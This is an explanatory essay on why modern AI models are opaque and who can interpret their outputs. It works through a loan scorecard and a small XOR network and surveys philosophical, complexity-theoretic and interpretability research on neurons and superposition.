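# Why modern AI models are opaque, and who can interpret their outputs

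## How a simple model and a neural network each produce an output

An artificial intelligence model is opaque to a person who cannot tell how or why it produced its output. A model is a procedure that uses numbers a computer has fitted to data to turn inputs into an output, such as a class like "spam", a score, a probability or a passage of text. Interpretability is how far a person can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. Opacity and interpretability both depend on the person, so a model can be opaque to a customer whose loan application it helped reject even if the engineer who built it understands it.

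Some causes of opacity are technical. Modern models draw on datasets too large for anyone to read, they produce probabilities, and they compute through many layers of numbers that nobody wrote. Other causes are human and institutional, such as a company's wish to keep its methods secret. Not every model is opaque, and the difference between an opaque model and a transparent one is easiest to see in two models small enough to work out by hand.

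### A scorecard

Suppose a lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. The lender records two input variables, the measured items that go into a model. Let *a* be 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and 0 if not. Let *b* be 1 if the applicant has had a bank account for less than a year and 0 if not. The model is:

log-odds = −2 + 2*a* + *b*

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back into a probability. An applicant with neither a new account nor a missed payment has log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance of default. A new account alone gives −1, or 27%. A missed payment alone gives 0, or 50%, and both give 1, or 73%.

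The three numbers in the formula are its weights, also called parameters, and each can be explained in a sentence. The −2 is the starting point for an applicant with a clean record. The 2 means that a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 7.4, whatever the age of the account. The 1 means that a new account multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The effect in percentage points is not constant: a missed payment adds 38 points for the holder of an old account and 46 for the holder of a new one. So even in this simple model, a reader who understands log-odds can see a constant rule that a reader of the percentages might miss.

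Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression, and lenders have used it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models this way and gave interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs included the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments.

### A network with two neurons

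A neural network places one or more layers of small computing units between the inputs and the output. Each unit, or neuron, combines its inputs and passes on one number, its activation. The following network has two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, and two neurons, *h*1 and *h*2:

*h*1 = max(0, *x*1 + *x*2)

*h*2 = max(0, *x*1 + *x*2 − 1)

*y* = *h*1 − 2·*h*2

The expression max(0, …) keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With inputs of 0 or 1, there are four cases:

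| *x*1 | *x*2 | *h*1 | *h*2 | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a rule called "exclusive or". The example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

Raising *x*1 from 0 to 1 raises the output if *x*2 is 0 and lowers it if *x*2 is 1. The weights on *x*1 don't show this, since both are +1, and in a scorecard a weight of +1 would mean that the input always raises the output. To see why *x*1 sometimes lowers it, one has to trace both neurons through to the output. *h*1 counts how many inputs are on. *h*2 stays at zero until both are on, and the last line then subtracts twice its value. A person can fully explain this network, but only by describing how all its numbers work together.

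A scorecard cannot do this job with the same two inputs. The textbook chapter shows that the best a weighted sum can do is output 0.5 in all four cases, because it must give *x*1 the same effect whatever *x*2 is. Stacking two weighted sums does not help, because the result is just another weighted sum. Without the max(0, …), the network reduces to *y* = 2 − *x*1 − *x*2, which gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 0.

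The older text *Learning Internal Representations* describes a way to avoid the problem by adding a third input that is 1 only when the first two are both 1. The formula *x*1 + *x*2 − 2·*x*3 then gives the right answers with no neurons in between, and every weight is readable again. But somebody has to know beforehand that the combination matters and write it in, which is easy with only two inputs. When the inputs are thousands of pixels or words, people mostly do not know which combinations matter, and this is the main reason for using neural networks.

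### How training sets the weights

The textbook's two-neuron network has weights chosen by hand. In practice, a procedure called gradient descent finds the weights. It starts with small random weights, runs the model on examples with known answers, and measures the error. For each weight, it then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It then repeats these steps.

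One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network above is unchanged except that the weight on *h*2 is −1 instead of −2. Three of the four outputs are still right, but when both inputs are on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so the average squared error over the four cases is 0.25. The gradient for this weight is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves from −1 to −1.25, and the error falls to about 0.14. The next step takes the weight to about −1.44, and further steps bring it closer to −2. The procedure uses only the error and the direction that reduces it, and the idea "both inputs are on" appears nowhere in it.

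Real training adjusts all the weights at once, and the final weights depend on the starting ones. A different network also computes exclusive or: *h*1 = max(0, *x*1 − *x*2), *h*2 = max(0, *x*2 − *x*1), *y* = *h*1 + *h*2. Each of its hidden neurons responds to one input without the other, rather than counting inputs. The two networks agree on all four training cases, but for an input outside them, such as *x*1 = 2 and *x*2 = 0, the counting network gives 0 and this one gives 2. The training cases therefore do not determine how a network computes its outputs or what it gives for other inputs. *Deep Feedforward Networks* adds that gradient descent would usually not find whole-number weights like these, even for so small a task.

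### From seven numbers to billions

The counting network has seven numbers, leaving out constants of zero, while a current language model has hundreds of billions or more. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of models, the largest with about 379 billion weights in 61 layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical summary of a Chinese model, reports 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers.

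A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. It turns each token of the user's text into a list of 6,144 numbers. Every layer recalculates these lists, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens and partly with neurons that work much like *h*1 and *h*2. In most layers, the model also selects 8 of 192 blocks of neurons for each token, so different tokens pass through different weights. At the end, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If there were only two tokens to choose from, this would be the scorecard's formula applied to the difference between their scores. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

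Most of the training follows the pattern of the previous section. The examples are stretches of text, the known answer is the token that came next, and the error is large when the model gave that token a low probability. This stage used 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages for the largest K2-Horizon model. The team then trained five separate copies by trial and error, each in one area such as web search or scientific reasoning, with a checking program to score the results. Merging the weights of the five copies into a single model took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained. Nobody wrote down how the finished model should carry out a search at any stage of the training.

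OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company designs the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result. The paper describes the resulting network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

### Data, probability and depth

The size of the training data is one cause of opacity. At five tokens a second, a brisk reading pace, one person would need about 96,000 years to read 15.1 trillion tokens, so nobody at the developer has read it all or could. Even reading it all would explain little about the model, since each weight is the sum of an enormous number of small adjustments, and a great many documents contributed to each weight. With the lender's scorecard, by contrast, an analyst who thinks the 2 for missed payments looks too high can pull out the past borrowers who missed a payment and count how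 many defaulted.

Probability makes outputs hard to interpret in a different way, and this applies to simple models too. If the scorecard is well calibrated (its stated probabilities match how often the events happen), its 73% means that about 73 in 100 such applicants default, but this applicant may or may not be one of them. With a language model, the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. An answer of 500 tokens involves 500 draws, and each draw changes the text from which the model calculates the probabilities for all later tokens. The user sees one finished answer and none of the alternatives that were nearly as likely, and the reason the model produced that answer may be partly chance.

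Depth is the main difference between a neural network and a scorecard. Even in a scorecard with a thousand input variables, every weight acts directly on the output. In a network of 61 layers, the effect of a weight in the third layer passes through 58 more layers, and the bends in each can enlarge, cancel or reverse it, as *x*2 reversed the effect of *x*1. The training data specify only the final output, not what the layers in between should compute, which is why engineers call them hidden layers. A neuron also may not represent just one feature (a learned concept or pattern), because networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

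### What publishing the code would cure

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state agency hides its system to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the scale and character of machine learning, whose calculations do not match the way people reason, even people who can read every line of the code.

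Publishing the code addresses only the first of these, and only partly. A neural network's code is mostly instructions for multiplying and adding, and the weights determine its behaviour. The two exclusive-or networks above could run on the same few lines of code with different weights. To end the secrecy, a developer also has to publish the weights, and preferably the training data.

Some developers now disclose a good deal about their models. Moonshot AI put the weights of its newer flagship model online for anyone to download, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. *K2-Horizon* observes that developers rarely release the data and decisions behind such models. Its team went much further and kept little secret, publishing the weights for its six models, 380 snapshots from the course of training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs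 and 17 collections of code. This helps researchers with the skill and the computers to rerun parts of the training or compare one snapshot with the next. People without the skill still can't make sense of the files, and publishing the 379 billion weights doesn't make them any easier to follow.

### Three tests of a transparent model

If openness is not enough to make a model understandable, we need a way to tell what is. Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several things, often without defining it, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

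The strictest test is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. A person could do this in about ten seconds for the scorecard and perhaps a minute for the two-neuron network. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion weights for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 750 years to produce one token. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, but he thinks human capacity is limited enough that opinions can differ by only a few powers of ten, and the gap between ten seconds and 750 years is more than nine powers of ten.

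Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp. Lipton's example is a step in a decision tree, "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The scorecard meets this requirement, while the two-neuron network is a borderline case because its neurons have meanings but its individual weights do not. Lipton also warns that readable weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The scorecard's 2 for missed payments likewise depends on the model also including the age of the account, and it could change if the lender added income.

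The third test, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and even a problem as simple as exclusive or has more than one solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three headings but defines algorithmic transparency as a mathematical path from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. A network with published weights arguably meets that definition but fails Lipton's, so readers need to know which one an author is using.

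Lipton's tests do not always favour simple models. A linear model with enough variables fails simulatability, and he argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also remarks that humans pass none of the three tests. People explain their decisions after the fact, and those explanations may have little to do with what went on in their brains. Models can also come with after-the-fact explanations, but whether such an explanation matches what the model computed is a separate question from whether the model is transparent.

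### The people around a system

How well a person can interpret a system depends partly on who they are, a distinction missing from Lipton's tests, which refer only to "a person". For example, the AI expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s followed rules written in symbols and could print a complete trace of their reasoning. Yet according to Preece, Harborne and colleagues in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, developers often found the traces hard to interpret and end users could barely understand them, because the steps did not resemble the way experts in the field think.

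*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking for whom a system is interpretable, and it lists six roles that people can have in relation to the system, which are given plainer names here. Makers build or own the system. Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs. Decision-makers act on those outputs, and affected people are subject to their decisions. Examiners audit or investigate the system. The sixth role is that of the people whose data was used to train the system, who may not know it exists.

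When someone applies for a loan, the clerk who types in the application is the operator. The senior staff who decided what happens at each score are the decision-makers, the applicant is the person affected, and a financial regulator may be the examiner. The clerk and the senior staff both belong to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which may not be the organisation that made it. One person can hold several roles, and the roles are not always clear. For a system that advises on medical treatment, the paper's authors debated whether the decision-maker is the doctor, who would be responsible for the choice, or the patient, who makes the final decision.

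People in each role have different questions about the same 73%. A maker wants to know whether the model is accurate and how to improve it. The clerk wants to know whether the details were entered correctly. The applicant wants to know what would lower the number, or how to challenge it. This can conflict with the lender's interests, because Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand too well. The fear has some basis, since Lipton mentions that people can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay.

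*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) finds the list of roles useful but too coarse. A doctor and a patient may both count as decision-makers, but they need different explanations because the doctor has studied medicine. The paper finds the usual alternative, a scale from novice to expert, no better because it leaves out what people know from experience. It instead describes what a person knows separately from what the person wants to do. Knowledge may come from formal study, practice with tools or personal experience, and it may concern machine learning, the field in question or the wider social setting. The aims include correcting the model, deciding how far to act on an output, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting it.

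Specialists may be trained in machine learning or in the field that the output concerns, while lay readers have neither kind of training. Dividing readers only into lay readers and specialists hides this difference. A heart surgeon, for example, may understand a table of weights no better than a patient does. Training also doesn't determine what people want from an output. Suresh and colleagues point out that lawyers and activists may want to contest an output as much as the person it concerns, and that people with no technical background sometimes spot errors that developers miss.

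Suresh and colleagues also report that many explanation methods have no stated audience and end up making most sense to the people who build models. For a loan decision, an explanation for model builders would refer to parts of the model, and one for a credit analyst might refer to past borrowers in the data. The researchers would call both explanations incomplete if they left out the reasons the data look as they do, such as lenders once refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

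## Arguments and proofs about why learned models are hard to explain

Philosophers of science worried about opacity in computer simulations before they worried about it in neural networks. Much of the later debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing whether its result holds. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of those elements, given the kind of being they are.

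The lender's scorecard is opaque in the weaker sense to an applicant who has never seen it, but showing the applicant its three numbers would fix that. A person would need centuries to check a large language model's arithmetic for a single token, so if every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to all of us.

Whether a network is opaque under this definition depends on which steps count as "relevant". Humphreys points out that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. If researchers could group a network's billions of multiplications into a few hundred meaningful steps, a person might know everything relevant without knowing each multiplication. The definition does not determine whether such a grouping exists. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees,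 which fits the case of an engineer who understands only some parts of a network.

### Opaque outputs and opaque training

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Doctors explain a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

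Søgaard then asks which properties of networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. Other writers had blamed size, continuous numbers, nonlinear functions such as max(0, …), hidden neurons with no fixed meaning, and training on small batches of data in sequence. He tests each property by adding it to a small model that everyone agrees is transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

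Size causes inference-opacity. A reader can see that eight positive words in a film review outweigh four negative ones, but loses track when thousands of words count. Training in sequence causes training-opacity even in a network with two weights, since each weight may reflect millions of examples in an order that nobody recorded. Nonlinearity does not cause opacity by itself, because an income tax with a threshold is nonlinear and people follow it well enough. Neurons without an everyday meaning do not cause it either. Physicists multiply volume by density and treat the product, mass, as a single quantity, and a hidden neuron that combines two inputs is no more mysterious.

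He also shows that the two kinds of opacity are independent. Training starts from random weights, so by an extraordinary accident a network could start with exactly the weights that another network reached after long training. Their outputs would be equally hard to explain, even though one network had never been trained, so the difficulty does not depend on how a network got its weights.

One objection is that the five properties may together make a model opaque even if none does so alone. Søgaard replies that he found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, and he proposes as an empirical hypothesis that none exists. His argument that size is sufficient for opacity has a weakness, however. A balanced decision tree with a million end points reaches each of them in about 20 questions, so a rejected applicant could follow the path to the rejection even though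 nobody could take in the whole tree. The tree is still opaque by Søgaard's definition, which concerns what a model does "in general". But understanding one output depends less on the model's size than on how much of the model took part in producing that output. A large part takes part in a scorecard with thousands of inputs or in a neural network.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, examine learning opacity, which they define as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of what results, such as how fast the error falls. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical description of how a state changes over time. The state is the full set of weights, the rule of change is gradient descent, and the training data are the environment. They then look for three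 properties that make complex systems in nature hard to understand.

One proposed reason learned models are hard to explain is that they are sensitive to their starting point. Population biologists use the formula *x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*) to model how one generation's size affects the next. Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is 0.53, while starting from 0.52 gives 0.996. The evidence for neural networks is less direct, because it concerns the rule for drawing the random starting weights rather than the exact weights. Stein and Raidl cite a 2010 experiment by Glorot and Bengio in which two such rules, differing only in their parameters, led to error rates up to 12 percentage points apart. In a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues, a network trained successfully under one rule and failed to train under another.

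The second property is feedback. Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount that depends on the current values of all the weights, so each change affects the next step for all of them. The counting network from the previous section shows this. When only the weight on *h*2 was free to change, it moved steadily from −1 towards −2. Suppose the weight on *h*1 can change as well, with the same step size of 0.5. In the first step, the weight on *h*1 falls from 1 to 0.5, and the weight on *h*2 falls from −1 to −1.25 as before. But because the weight on *h*1 is now lower, the weight on *h*2 goes back up to about −1.19 in the next step. A person can work out why this happens with two weights, but large models have billions. Stein and Raidl argue that feedback may be one reason researchers have no workable theory of how individual weights move, and so rely on experiments. Those experiments are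 subject to the usual problems of statistical inference, including bias and results that others cannot reproduce.

Networks are also sensitive to the content and order of their training data. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its accuracy on new images depended on whether it first trained on an easier set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when it switched to the harder set. In a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

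Stein and Raidl concede that machine learning researchers have an advantage over biologists and meteorologists. They have the algorithm, the data and the code, so they do not have to guess at the laws of the system or measure its starting state. But the researchers lack pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the broad consequences of a choice without running the whole calculation.

### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

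Stein and Raidl conclude from these three properties that some opacity may be irreducible. Removing sensitivity and feedback would change how networks learn, so the opacity seems inherent in the method. They add that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable models from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

By Søgaard's own test, the scorecard is a reason to doubt that feedback is enough to cause opacity. Gradient descent can fit a scorecard too, and each weight's step still depends on all the other weights. But training settles on a single solution, and a lender can explain what the final weights mean without knowing how training reached them. The cause of opacity seems to be feedback in a system that can reach many different solutions.

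The evidence on sensitivity also shows that people can learn to predict some of the effects. Readers of the 2015 experiment know which rule for setting starting weights to avoid in that kind of network. Koh and Liang designed their change to the image to produce the effect it had, so calculation can predict effects that people can't foresee by looking at the image.

A system can also be understandable in outline without being predictable in detail. Stein and Raidl mention the standard predator-prey equations, which describe how the two populations rise and fall without modeling any single hunt. Their suggestion that researchers might find a similarly coarse description of neural networks is in tension with the talk of a pipe dream.

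The largest gap in the argument is the step from training to outputs. The argument makes it likely that nobody will ever fully explain why a particular weight in a large network has the value it has, but it does not show that nobody can explain the network's outputs. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would help to explain predictions. This is plausible, but it does not follow that predictions can't be explained without that understanding. As the case of the two identical networks showed, someone might still be able to read a network's weights even if its training history can't be recovered.

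### What it costs to answer a question about a model

Proofs in computer science bear more directly on outputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a given input. It considers three main questions, for models whose inputs and output are all yes or no.

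Suppose the lender rejects everyone whose chance of default is 50% or more, and consider a rejected applicant with both a missed payment and a new account. One way to explain the rejection is to find the smallest change to the inputs that would flip it. Removing the missed payment is enough, since the chance of default then falls to 27%. Another is to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees rejection whatever the others are. The missed payment is enough by itself, because the chance is then 50% or 73%, depending on whether the account is new. A third is to fix some inputs and count how many ways of filling in the rest lead to rejection. If the lender knows only that the account is new, one of the two ways does.

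In the counting network with both inputs on, changing either input flips the output, so the output is guaranteed only if both inputs are held fixed. Anyone can check this by listing the four cases, but the number of cases doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs give about a million cases, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the amount of computation needed depends on whether there is a shortcut that avoids listing them all.

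A linear classifier outputs yes when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A simple method finds the smallest change to the inputs that would change the output. It ranks the inputs by how strongly each one pushes towards the present output, then flips them in that order until the output changes. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which branches may merge and no path asks the same question twice. Decision trees are a special case. To find the smallest change in a decision diagram, a program can work backwards from the end points and record at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the other answer.

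No such shortcut works for every multilayer network, if some widely believed assumptions of computer science hold, because neurons can act as logic gates. The neuron max(0, 1 − *x*) computes "not", and max(0, *x*1 + *x*2 − 1), which is *h*2 in the counting network, computes "and". Connecting such neurons can produce a network that encodes any logical puzzle, so a method that quickly counted completions for every network would also quickly count the solutions to every puzzle.

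| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that fixes the output | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set of inputs fixes the output | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Count of completions | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, remaining hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question instantly. #P-complete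 problems are hard counting problems.

No question in the table is easier to answer for networks than for linear models or trees, which supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain. But linear models and trees each have a hard question too. For decision trees, it is which set of inputs is the smallest that fixes the output. The inputs tested along a path through the tree always fix the output, but some of them may be unnecessary. For example, if a tree first tests income and then, on both branches, rejects anyone who missed a payment, the path to a rejection includes income even though the missed payment alone determines the result. A program can quickly remove unnecessary inputs one at a time, but the remaining set may not be the smallest possible, and finding the smallest is NP-complete.

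Counting problems about linear classifiers are hard only when the weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears if the weights are small whole numbers, like those in the scorecard. Even with long weights, a program can quickly get a good approximation of the count. For multilayer networks, neither small weights nor approximation removes the difficulty.

Finding the smallest change is already NP-complete for networks of only a few layers, so NP-completeness cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer theory that treats the number of allowed changes as small compared with the network. On a further unproved assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, they show that the question is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. Søgaard regards depth as just one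 more way that size adds to a model's complexity, but in this theorem depth is a separate factor.

### Circuits, rival explanations and shares

Many researchers want to find circuits, small parts of a network that might carry out one of its abilities, more than they want to answer questions about inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that basic versions of this search are intractable in the worst case for ordinary multilayer networks, and that accepting an approximate answer does not generally help. Researchers can still find circuits by trial and error, but with no guarantee of finding the best one.

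Even a successful search for a mechanistic explanation, an account of the algorithm that a network's parts carry out, may find more than one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether such explanations are unique. One algorithm can fit several different combinations of activations in the same network equally well.

The counting network has a related ambiguity. The previous section described it as counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two if both are. It is just as accurate to say that the network computes "at least one" and subtracts "both", because *h*1 − *h*2 is 1 whenever at least one input is on, and the output equals (*h*1 − *h*2) − *h*2. In the first description, *h*1 represents a count. In the second, the difference between the two neurons represents "at least one", and *h*1 has no particular meaning alone. Either description is enough to predict or adjust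 the network, but choosing one as the true account of its reasoning requires a further standard. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the question of whether a unique explanation is needed.

Attributions, which give each input variable a share of the output, can be identical for two models that behave differently. The counting network outputs 0 when both inputs are off and also when both are on. Suppose an attribution method explains the second case by comparing it with the first. If the shares must add up to the change in the output, and inputs with interchangeable roles must get equal shares, then both shares are zero. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same shares, even though switching off just one input would flip the counting network's output. A different starting point would give different shares, so the reader also needs to know what the method compared the input with.

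### From the worst case to a particular network

The hardness theorems apply to whole classes of models, not to individual networks. They rule out a general tool that quickly finds, for every possible network, the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output. A network in a hard class can still be easy to understand. The counting network is one example, since a child could fill in its table. The proofs work by building networks that encode hard puzzles, whereas a network trained on loan records or photographs may have a regular structure that makes the same questions easy. Only examining such networks can show whether it does. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

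The theorems imply that translating some neural networks into decision trees takes impractically long, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which is widely believed to be impossible. If the translation were always quick, one could find the smallest input change that alters any network's output by translating the network and using the quick method for trees. This limits Søgaard's argument, which takes the fact that networks can generally be translated into trees as evidence that they are no less open to inspection.

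An answer that a computer can find quickly may also be useless to a person. The first three questions in the table count as easy for a linear classifier with a million inputs, but the smallest set of inputs that fixes an output might have 40,000 members. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human judgement. Their theorems cover how hard it is to compute an explanation, not whether anybody could use it.

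### Opacity relative to a reader and a question

Which class of models looks hardest to explain in the table depends on the question. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine argue that opacity in general depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want. They object to treating neural networks as inherently opaque and linear models or lists of rules as inherently transparent. For example, scientists who model human vision on computers often find neural networks more transparent than systems of rules, because a network shows how something built like a brain could see. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism.

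On this view, computer scientists call networks opaque because their job is to check how systems function, and networks make that difficult. Facchini and Termine use the term "access opacity" for the difficulty of knowing a system's data, training procedure or finished model. Semantic opacity is the lack of a usable meaning for what the model has learned, as when an analyst can read a weight but doesn't know what it stands for. Link opacity arises in science when a model provides too little information about the causes or mechanisms of what it predicts, even if every weight is readable.

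Tomsett and colleagues had already asked to whom a system is interpretable. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that interpretability also depends on the question someone brings. A developer and a regulator can study the same chart of attributions and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual measures of a good explanation, such as faithfulness, describe how it relates to the model, not to what somebody wanted to know. The paper recommends keeping a record of each decision, rather than producing one better explanation or a separate one for each audience. The record would give several legitimate questions their own marked answers and leave any disagreements between the answers visible.

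The relational view explains much that the theorems leave out, but it doesn't make opacity purely subjective. No one, whatever their training, can answer a question that requires following a large network's calculation step by step. Changing the question can make following the calculation unnecessary. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision can have the lender run the model again with the new figure.

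### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often use a model to understand the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to this understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity.

She begins with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling invented and ran with coins on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model is easy to understand, but it shows only that mild preferences could produce segregation. Showing that they do so in real cities takes surveys and housing data, and until researchers had some, the model did not explain segregation in any actual city.

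Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white patients in its training data. Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical conditions. It shows that old records contain signs of later disease, but some of those signs may be a doctor's decision to order a test rather than anything in the patient's body. The last network guesses from dating-site photographs whether people are gay or straight. Its makers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it partly relied on grooming and pose. Because the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan attributes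 the large differences in what scientists can learn from them to the outside evidence.

The comparison is persuasive about very simple models, since a readable formula with no evidence behind it explains nothing. It is less convincing as an argument that opacity hardly matters. Somebody had to find out what the third network responded to before they could know it relied on grooming, and opacity makes that harder. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some high-level knowledge of how a model works, and she thinks methods that highlight the important areas of an image provide enough. Her argument therefore depends on whether those highlights accurately reflect what the model computed. She also sets aside questions about the model itself, and grants that a black box can prevent people from answering them. Loan applicants usually ask this kind of question, and good evidence about why people default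 does not explain why this model gave 73%.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method without understanding how it works, as long as other methods independently check its results. They see little need for interpretable methods where such checks exist. One of their examples shows how hard this condition can be to meet. Astronomers interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using simulations of hot plasma that are themselves opaque to their users. A learning method that depended on those simulations would inherit their faults, and comparing its results with the same simulations would not reveal them.

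## Experiments on whether the parts of a neural network can be read

Hardness proofs describe the worst case, so they don't show whether the networks people train have parts that a person can read. Researchers can test this by experiment, because they can record every activation in a network, switch off any neuron and see how the output changes. For years most researchers thought the neurons were too tangled to read directly, but in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued that this view was largely mistaken.

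### The neuron for cats and cars

Much of the early work examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, found that many of the network's neurons seemed understandable. The essay also traced circuits, in which some neurons build on others. Detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into a detector for dog heads, and detectors for wheels and windows feed into one for cars. Some circuits compute "exclusive or", the rule from the two-neuron network, over visual patterns.

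Other neurons did not fit this picture. The best-known one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to trace. If a later neuron has a large weight on the cat-and-car neuron, researchers cannot tell from the weight whether it is there because of the cats, the cars or both.

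Polysemanticity is an observed phenomenon, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing it with any one explanation for it. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping ways.

### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network must represent three features, A, B and C, with only two numbers. Two numbers describe a point on a flat sheet, so each feature can have its own arrow from the centre. A's arrow ends at (1, 0), B's at (−0.5, 0.87) and C's at (−0.5, −0.87), which puts them 120 degrees apart. The network adds the arrows of the active features to get a single point. A later neuron reads one feature back by multiplying each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the two results.

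| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | After dropping negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

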